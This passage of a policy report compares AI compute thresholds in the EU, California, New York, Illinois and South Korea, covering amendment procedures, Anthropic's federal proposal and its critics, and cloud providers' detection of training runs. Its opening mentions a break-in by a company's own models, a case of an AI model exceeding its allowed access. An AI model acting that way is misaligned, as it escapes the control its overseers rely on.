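Only the recommendation on incidents bears directly on the Hugging Face case. A wider definition of an incident would require a company to report a break-in by its own models even if nobody was hurt. The cap on self-improvement addresses McCandlish's concern about faster progress from the same compute, which a threshold on the size of one training run cannot capture.

The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, treats which companies to cover as one of the first choices in carrying out the existing law. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws. On that view, the missing Claude models are a problem even if they are all safe, because the state will learn less about the models people use.

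### Does 10^25 cover too much?

The European Commission aimed its threshold at a handful of companies, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had twelve companies on it. The list included Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1×10^25, and Inflection-2, a 2023 model with almost exactly 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

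A 10^25 FLOP training run is no longer a major commitment for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours and 10^26 in less than two days. Although OpenAI uses much of that capacity to answer its users, a 10^25 run is now weak evidence of a company's ambitions.

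*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, including perhaps two dozen from before 2025. It also forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, or about 60 between 2025 and 2028. The rest of the new models would be laggards, suggesting few at the low end of the forecast and about 200 at the high end.

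These totals overstate the Commission's work because they include models that developers have since withdrawn, and because one company's models can share much of the same paperwork. The cost of supervision depends more on the number of companies, which has grown more slowly than the number of models. The EU's threshold covers many models that are no longer the most advanced, but such models are not necessarily harmless, and nobody has yet shown that the duties are wasted on them.

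Some models that worry regulators are below even 10^25. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with that much compute and found none, and it judged that no image generator had reached the threshold either. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American policymakers in early 2025, is not among the 33.

McCandlish's disclosure makes it harder to defend the obvious remedy, a higher EU threshold. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would remove Aramco's model and most of the others on the mid-2025 list from the presumption, but also most of the Claude models of 2026. The Commission could designate those Claude models individually, but only if it knew which ones to examine.

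## How is each threshold changed, and who wants it moved?

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law, and South Korea's government can change its 10^26 threshold by decree. California, New York and Illinois can change their 10^26 thresholds only by a vote of the state legislature. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to adopt a lower one.

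### The EU's delegated act

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 sets the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it at the same time to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote.
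3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. If either does, the whole act fails, because they cannot amend it.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. Otherwise it lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless either institution opposes this.

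The panel of independent scientists has no vote on changing the threshold, and Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to consult it first. The panel advises the AI Office on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and can send alerts about particular models. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society more generally.

An act that the Commission adopted in January 2027 could apply by April, or by July if Parliament or the Council took the extra three months. At Epoch AI's long-run growth rate of fivefold a year, the compute of leading models would grow about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six. The procedure is therefore quick enough to keep up with that growth if the Commission chooses to start it.

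Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies pass 10^25, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model needs less compute to reach a given ability. Relief for European companies is not among the examples, so the Commission would have to justify a higher number on technical grounds. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators by the same procedure, so it could in principle raise the threshold and use test scores to cover efficient models below it.

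### California's yearly recommendations

California's procedure is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The aim is for the first to cover models at the frontier, the second to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and the third to cover those with ample resources. The department must weigh five factors:

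- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them, and the earlier the better
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

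These factors favour keeping a compute threshold in some form, since developers can calculate their compute in advance. Compute does badly on the last factor, because outsiders can rarely check the total. The revenue test does better on that factor, at least for companies that publish accounts.

The first factor also requires the department to align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of California's law. No such definition exists now. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would probably have to recommend the same number, and if Congress adopted 10^26, the department would find it hard to recommend anything lower. The EU's threshold has less weight because the department only has to consider international standards, and an EU law may not count as one.

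The California Department of Technology reviewed only the public comments it received before 1 June 2026. Those comments came before Anthropic published its proposal, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish revealed that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26. The department can still consider these events because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

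Nothing changes until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto the bill.

An earlier draft of the law would have made the threshold much easier to change by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to meet opponents' objections, according to *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies gained some protection from an official who might widen the law, but they also lost a quick way to get relief if the threshold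 became too low.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so changing it requires an amending law. New York's regulators can make rules under the RAISE Act, but an agency cannot normally replace a number set by statute. The legislature can act quickly, though, and New York's rewrote the Act's thresholds within about three months of when the governor first signed it.

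Illinois left the compute threshold unchanged but went further than other states by adding an audit duty. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill passed the state House unanimously, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article argues that the longer Congress waits, the more chance states have to raise the standard that a federal law must meet.

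South Korea's compute threshold is set in a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The science ministry would draft the change, normally give the public at least 40 days to comment, and take it to the cabinet and the president. The decree also contains the two other conditions, on advanced technology and serious risk, so the government could widen or narrow the rule without changing the 10^26 threshold.

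| Threshold | Who can change it | Who can stop the change | When a change begun in January 2027 could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission | Parliament or Council | Spring or summer 2027 |
| California, 10^26 | Legislature | Governor, by veto | January 2028, or sooner with two thirds of each house |
| New York, 10^26 | Legislature | Governor, by veto | On the date in the amending law |
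| Illinois, 10^26 | Legislature | Governor, by veto | Normally January 2028 |
| South Korea, 10^26 | Government | No vote in the National Assembly | Within several months |

### The case for raising the EU's number

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision and wanted providers to be able to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allows this, so they presumably wanted an easier way to do it.

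The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did leave Article 51 unchanged. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. It does not appear to have proposed a delegated act by early December 2026. The procedure takes months, so the delay of more than a year looks deliberate.

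The argument about local firms is stronger in the EU than in California, because the EU has no revenue test. A company with 50 staff that trains a model with 1.1×10^25 FLOP is presumed to have a systemic-risk model, just as Google would be. But few European companies had trained a model that large when France and Germany made their case. Mistral was the only EU developer among the twelve on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Most of the models that a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted from the presumption were American.

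A smaller increase would have removed the presumption from fewer models. Doubling the threshold would have removed it from nine of the 25 models on that list that have a compute figure, and kept it for the larger ones.

The Commission could instead apply its original reasoning again. In 2023, 10^25 was a little under half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of the time. The largest known run is now about 5×10^26, so the same proportion gives roughly 2.4×10^26, well above the number in American state laws. This would be a bad result, because a threshold at that level would miss at least as many of the 2026 Claude models as 10^26 does. The largest run was a fair guide to how much compute the most capable models used in 2023, but it is a worse guide now.

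### Anthropic's case for 10^25 in the United States

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal rules should cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic bases the compute number on its current understanding of how much compute it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that this amount may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter statement of the proposal, justifies new rules by the pace of progress. It points out that models could barely write code a few years before Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws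 in 2026. That supports stricter duties for the strongest models, but neither document contains evidence for setting the threshold at 10^25 rather than, say, 5×10^25.

A government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year and might get the power to make rules. This would be closer to the EU's procedure, or to the power that California's lawmakers took away from the Attorney General, than to California's current procedure.

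The proposal lowers the compute threshold but is in some ways narrower than California's law. The table applies three sets of rules to hypothetical developers. "Research" means yearly spending on AI research and development.

| Developer and its largest model | EU now | California now | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $20 million revenue, $100 million research; 3×10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
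| Start-up, $50 million revenue, $800 million research; 2×10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Laboratory, no revenue, $2 billion research; 2×10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties | All duties |
| AI company, $5 billion revenue from AI; 6×10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | All duties |
| Industrial group, $50 billion revenue, $100 million of it from AI, $300 million research; 2×10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | None |

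California counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. Anthropic's framework would also exempt developers with little revenue unless their research budgets passed $1 billion. The lower compute threshold would mostly add models from rich developers, including Anthropic's own.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks attacked the proposal again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a federal law. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He said smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much stronger systems, a cost that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

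The hundredfold gap is doubtful. Epoch AI's largest known run is about 50 times the proposed number, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 exceeded it by less than a factor of ten, if at all. The claim about independent developers is wrong if the bill keeps the framework's size conditions, because they neither earn $500 million from AI nor spend $1 billion on research. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the draft bill circulating in Congress represents the framework's proposals, which implies that it keeps those conditions.

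Sacks has a better argument about mid-sized companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A company with $500 million in AI revenue, less than a hundredth as much, would have the same duties, including a public risk report every six months, an outside evaluator, regular penetration tests (attempts to break into its own systems) and a security programme. Some of the cost would grow with the size of the company, but the fixed part would take a far larger share of the smaller company's revenue.

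His prediction that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", which 24/7 Wall St. quoted in October, depends on two questions that the framework leaves open. The first is what counts as revenue from AI. If it includes every sale of software with an AI feature, many ordinary software companies would pass $500 million. The second is whether a company that builds on someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, a firm that adds a small amount of training to an open model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would have a covered model.

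The compute condition will also exclude fewer firms over time. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for the cost of a 10^25 run is $7 million, or 1.4% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million. Any company of that size could afford to exceed the threshold if it wanted to train a large model, so in practice coverage would depend on the size conditions. Sacks is right that 10^25 alone would be a poor way to identify frontier companies, but nobody has proposed using it alone in the United States.

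He also objects to any new regulator, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the state offices that license American drivers. He expects it would create long queues for testing and approval and give China an advantage. Sacks describes Anthropic's strategy as regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules that it can meet but its rivals can't. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending. He had earlier written that Anthropic supported California's $500 million exemption to protect start-ups. The table above largely supports his claim for start-ups, but less so for a company that has just outgrown the exemption.

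### Objections from the other side

Many advocates of stricter AI rules also dislike the draft bill, mostly for reasons unrelated to its compute threshold. The government could block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the laboratories they examined.

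*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that critics considered the leaked draft weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. The draft sets no standards or licences for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest check at the lowest price. On this view, lowering a threshold achieves little if the duties it triggers are weak.

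The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This and the framework's size conditions together could leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now. For example, the start-up in the table with a 2×10^26 model must publish a report and notify California of serious accidents. It would lose both duties under a federal law that replaced those rules and exempted it. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Its June framework opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed.

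Other federal drafts would keep the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act uses this figure, as the states do, and covers only developers that also meet a revenue condition. It would therefore drop the lighter duties that California places on lower-revenue developers.

If Congress passed either number, California's duty to align would probably apply, because federal drafts define catastrophic risk in similar terms. The definition in *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, for example, closely follows California's. The Department of Technology would struggle to argue that a federal rule about the same risks conflicted with the state law's purposes.

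A federal change is unlikely to come quickly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the White House may respond coolly. Amodei's proposals have also been received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review.

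### If the numbers cross

Europe and the American reformers disagree less than their different compute thresholds imply. The EU threshold has to both identify risky models and spare small companies, because the law has no other size test. A government that wants to help a local start-up therefore has to ask for a higher threshold. American proposals spare small companies through revenue and spending conditions, so they can lower the compute threshold without affecting start-ups. The EU could do the same by adding a size condition, but that would probably require an ordinary amendment to the Act, since the Commission's power covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators.

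Without such a change, the EU threshold could end up above the US one. The table shows what would happen to a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 and the United States adopted Anthropic's conditions. It assumes that the Commission does not designate the model individually.

| EU number | American rule | Model from a company with $5 billion in AI revenue | Same model from a small start-up |
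|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^26 | Covered in the EU | Covered in the EU |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | Covered nowhere | Covered nowhere |
| 10^25 | 10^25 with size conditions | Covered in both | Covered in the EU |
| 10^26 | 10^25 with size conditions | Covered in the United States | Covered nowhere |

The outcome in the second row is the easiest to reach, because the Commission could make this change alone within months. The EU and California would then have the same threshold without any agreement, and a model of this size would fall outside the heavier rules in both. Coverage would still not match exactly, because the EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data and California may not.

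In the last row, the large company still has duties in one place, but under American rules instead of European ones. The start-up no longer has systemic-risk duties anywhere. Supporters of the size conditions would accept that to protect competition. But the model is the same in both columns, so it can do the same things for a start-up's customers as for a large company's.

Each side could also end up responding to a threshold that the other is about to replace. California's department may consider the EU's 10^25 in the report due on 1 January 2027. If the Commission then adopted a higher threshold that month, it could take effect before California's legislature finished voting on a bill to match the old one.

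## Can cloud providers tell when a customer crosses a threshold?

A cloud provider can calculate the maximum computing a customer could have done on its chips. It usually can't tell how much of it went into a single model, which is what the legal thresholds are based on. The reporting duties in the EU, the American states and South Korea fall on developers, so officials have little to compare a developer's figure with. Providers' records are the nearest thing to an independent check, and providers already keep them to bill customers and run their data centres.

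### What a provider records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews with commercial providers and published privacy policies to establish what providers collect.

| Record | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
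| Power draw and network traffic of the cluster | Whether the chips are busy and working together | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory (some providers only) | How much of the peak speed the customer used | Only by changing the work, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and model settings | What the computing produced | Providers do not normally keep or inspect these |

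Network records help identify training because the chips that train a model constantly exchange results and need fast connections. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a model. Internet traffic is another clue, since a training run has little of it, while a model that serves the public sends and receives data all day.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how, under this scheme, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

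### An example: 10,000 chips for 60 days

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 60 days. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 10,000 × 10^15 × 5.2×10^6 = 5.2×10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation they would perform 1.8×10^25 FLOP.

From this the provider can tell that the customer may have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25, since a single model that used a fifth of the ceiling would have crossed it. The provider can also tell that nobody trained a model past California's 10^26 on these chips alone, since that would take nearly twice the ceiling. This holds even if the customer used 8-bit numbers, which many chips process about twice as fast. Reaching 10^26 would then take 96% utilisation, and the highest rate Epoch AI collected was 62%.

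The provider can estimate a customer's total compute before the rental ends. At full utilisation, the total would pass 10^25 operations on day 12, and at an assumed 35% utilisation, it would pass on day 34. If the provider measures chip activity, it can replace the assumed 35% with the actual figure. Power draw gives a rougher estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a measured total is only an upper limit for any one model, since the provider doesn't know which operations belonged to which job.

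The table shows what the same 1.8×10^25 FLOP could mean. The provider might have identical bills in all five cases.

| What the customer did | Largest model's total | Over a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one model | 1.8×10^25 | EU |
| Trained two equal models | 9×10^24 | Neither |
| Spent half on failed experiments and half on one model | 9×10^24 on the EU's count | Neither |
| Continued training its own model, which already had 9×10^25 from another provider | 1.08×10^26 | EU and California |
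| Answered users' questions with a finished model | No training | Neither |

No single provider can solve the problem in the fourth row. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record a customer's rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate on one cloud can be a sign of a large run that continues elsewhere. They also want providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator could combine the reports. None of the laws compared here provides for this.

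A provider would also need to set its screening level carefully. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But those inputs give about 1.6×10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. A provider that screened only customers with 60,000 or more chips would therefore miss some runs above the threshold.

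### Telling training from other work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed as an open question whether providers could use the data they already hold to tell if a training job exceeds a threshold. Some early evidence came from researchers who used records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT to build a classifier that distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

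Three tests from 2026 go further, and each takes its measurements at a different place.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They sampled these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model), and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Training has a physical signature because its backward step makes it use about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

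The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. With an unfamiliar chip model, it was at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary work. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult unfamiliar disguises, but it was at least 99.6% when disguised training was spread over several chips. That is encouraging for large runs, but the biggest machine in the test had eight chips and the average run lasted about three minutes.

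For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. The easiest part of training to recognise was the parameter update, which is limited by memory speed and therefore draws power more quietly than the steps before it. Against deliberate disguises, the hardened detector caught at least 99% of training in three of four cases and 48–88% in the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

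Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on a building's electricity supply could detect AI training. Training on many chips alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Their detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

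With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, the detector would flag an innocent data centre about three times a day, since a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers therefore combined the evidence over a whole day, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. Under the strongest disguise they tried, the combined test flagged 87% of runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing for the same result.

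This third test used only simulated power recordings, and the researchers had to invent their own model of the power that inference uses. Some legitimate work might also trigger the detector, including large batches of inference and other computing with a regular cycle. The simulated building devoted 90% of its AI power to one main job, but a cloud data centre may house many customers, so the provider would probably need a meter on each large customer's section.

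Even when they recognise training, none of the three detectors measures the total compute that went into a model. To estimate that, a provider would have to combine the classification with the chip-hours used, and it would still not know whether two months of training produced one model or two.

### How ready is verification in the hardware?

A cloud customer can change the work it runs, but the provider controls the machine and can normally trust its readings. A data centre's owner controls both the work and the machine, so it could send a regulator false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that monitoring an owner would need protected readings, a signed channel to the regulator and software that the owner cannot replace. An outside probe or meter avoids the problem of false readings from the machine, but someone has to install it and guard it against tampering.

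Ansari's taxonomy rated the main proposals in April 2026, before the three tests.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Deployable now | Each provider has only its own |
| Classifying work from usage data | Deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | Accuracy falls when customers disguise or divide their work |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | A refused customer can go elsewhere |
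| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing draws power too |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways to count operations on the chip. The first would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each deducting from an authorised allowance. With under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The second would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof casing and route everything that enters or leaves the chip through that processor. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published its effect on the chip's speed. The third and cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already have. Ansari suggests this for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and the sealed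 processor for cases that need more assurance.

A customer could also volunteer proof of what it ran. The H100 and some other chips have a protected area that can certify what code ran there without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues think developers might one day use this to show a provider or regulator how much computing a training run took, but as of 2024 the method was unproven in commercial use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest detecting training by watching for repeated changes to a model's weights in memory, a method they rate as less than three years from ready. They reject number formats as a reliable sign of training because developers now train large models in low precision too.

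### False alarms and privacy

Even low error rates can produce mostly false flags when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, of which 20 are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five flags would be wrong. The provider can avoid most of these false flags by first using its billing records to rule out jobs too small to cross the threshold. If only 40 jobs could have used more than 10^25 operations, and these included all 20 training runs, it would expect less than one false flag.

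Heim and colleagues recommend a similar sequence. The provider would list the few hardware set-ups that can train a frontier model, check the identity of anyone who rents one, and ask what they will use it for. It would then check the answer with automatic classification and investigate further where the result was unclear. If it flagged a customer by mistake, it would question them before making any report.

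How much privacy customers lose depends on the kind of record. Chip-hours reveal very little beyond what the provider needs for the bill. Detailed measurements reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design and weights of models, and in some cases users' text. Their own detector worked almost as well with only one in 256 of the samples, so a regulator could probably record much less than the probe can measure. Reading the customer's code would reveal more than any of these records, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable.

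Billing records seem to provide the most information for the effort involved. They can show that most customers are far below a threshold, and they identify the few a regulator should ask about. Classification adds useful evidence on those few, though no published test is strong enough to justify a penalty by itself.

### The US proposal of 2024

The United States came close to requiring reports from cloud providers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own them. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

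A second part concerned AI training. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign customer that it knew had led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The report would have included:

- the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates and the type of chip
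- how the customer protected the model's weights, and any thefts in the past four years

A provider could estimate the number of operations from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer about past thefts. In the proposal's examples, the provider learns about the training from its contract or has other reason to believe the customer plans it. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits. The department did not propose that providers monitor every job for signs of training.

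The proposal contained no compute figure. The department would have defined the covered models in separate notices, which it could update as technology changed. According to Heim and colleagues, the executive order behind the proposal covered models above 10^26 operations, so our customer with 10,000 chips would not have qualified. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs $70 million, so the penalty on a rental of that size could reach $140 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

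The largest gap in the proposed US rule was that it covered only foreign customers. OpenAI could have trained a model of any size on Microsoft's cloud without Microsoft having to report it, because OpenAI is American. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the reporting duty to domestic customers at frontier scale. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal already went too far. It argued that the rule could undermine trust in American providers abroad by making it look as though the US government was interfering with their foreign users, and that the administration had not shown why the rule was needed. The objection that the proposal went too far applies most strongly to the identity checks, which covered foreign customers of every size, although very few would ever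 have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finished it since. The proposal's reports on AI training rested on Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. Its identity checks rest on a January 2021 order that addresses an emergency over cyber threats, and a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) said those threats continued. The administration could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the training reports.

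### Developers that own their data centres

Rules for cloud providers have little effect on a developer that trains on its own chips, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own provider, so that it could not escape the rules by calling the computing internal. That would close the legal gap, but the records would then come from the company that officials are trying to check. The problem is milder when the provider is a close business partner of the developer, as Microsoft has been for OpenAI and Amazon for Anthropic. Such a provider has independent records but little reason to volunteer doubts about its partner.

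Biden's order required owners to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of 10,000 chips has a tenth of that speed, but at 35% utilisation it would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 months. A developer could therefore have trained a model above the order's main threshold on an unreported cluster, though it would still have had to report the model.

Outsiders can trace many of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, so the cluster in the example is at the edge of what they can find. Satellite images show a data centre's location and rough size, but not whether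 it is training a model.

The electricity meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested would be most useful in a developer's own data centre, because one job is more likely to dominate there and the owner's software cannot alter the reading. They have not yet tried it on a real data centre, and a regulator would need legal power to install one.

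## What can developers gain from the differences?

Developers gain almost nothing by moving a data centre, because the EU and South Korea apply their rules based on where people use a model. A developer can legally save on compliance by keeping a model below a threshold or out of Europe, but for a large company either option usually costs more than complying.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on ways around the EU's AI Act, explains that high compliance costs tempt companies to avoid as much of the law as they can, while heavy fines give them a reason to stay within its letter. To avoid rules triggered by a compute threshold, a company could train its model abroad, stop training just below the threshold, choose a favourable way of counting compute, move the work to a smaller company, or hold back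 a release.

### Moving the training run

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A company that trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP in Texas and sells access to it in Germany therefore has the same duties as one that trained it in Frankfurt. A provider established outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release.

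The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include paid access over the internet, free downloads, chatbots, phone apps and copies on a customer's own machines. It also includes some unreleased models that a company uses in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that assessed European loan applications with its own unreleased model could therefore have a provider's duties.

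Selling through a foreign intermediary doesn't remove the duties either. If an American developer licenses its model to a Canadian software company that builds it into a product and sells it in France, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid that role by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU, but the Canadian company then becomes the provider of a model it did not train. Few software companies would want that, so the exclusion would probably keep the product out of the EU.

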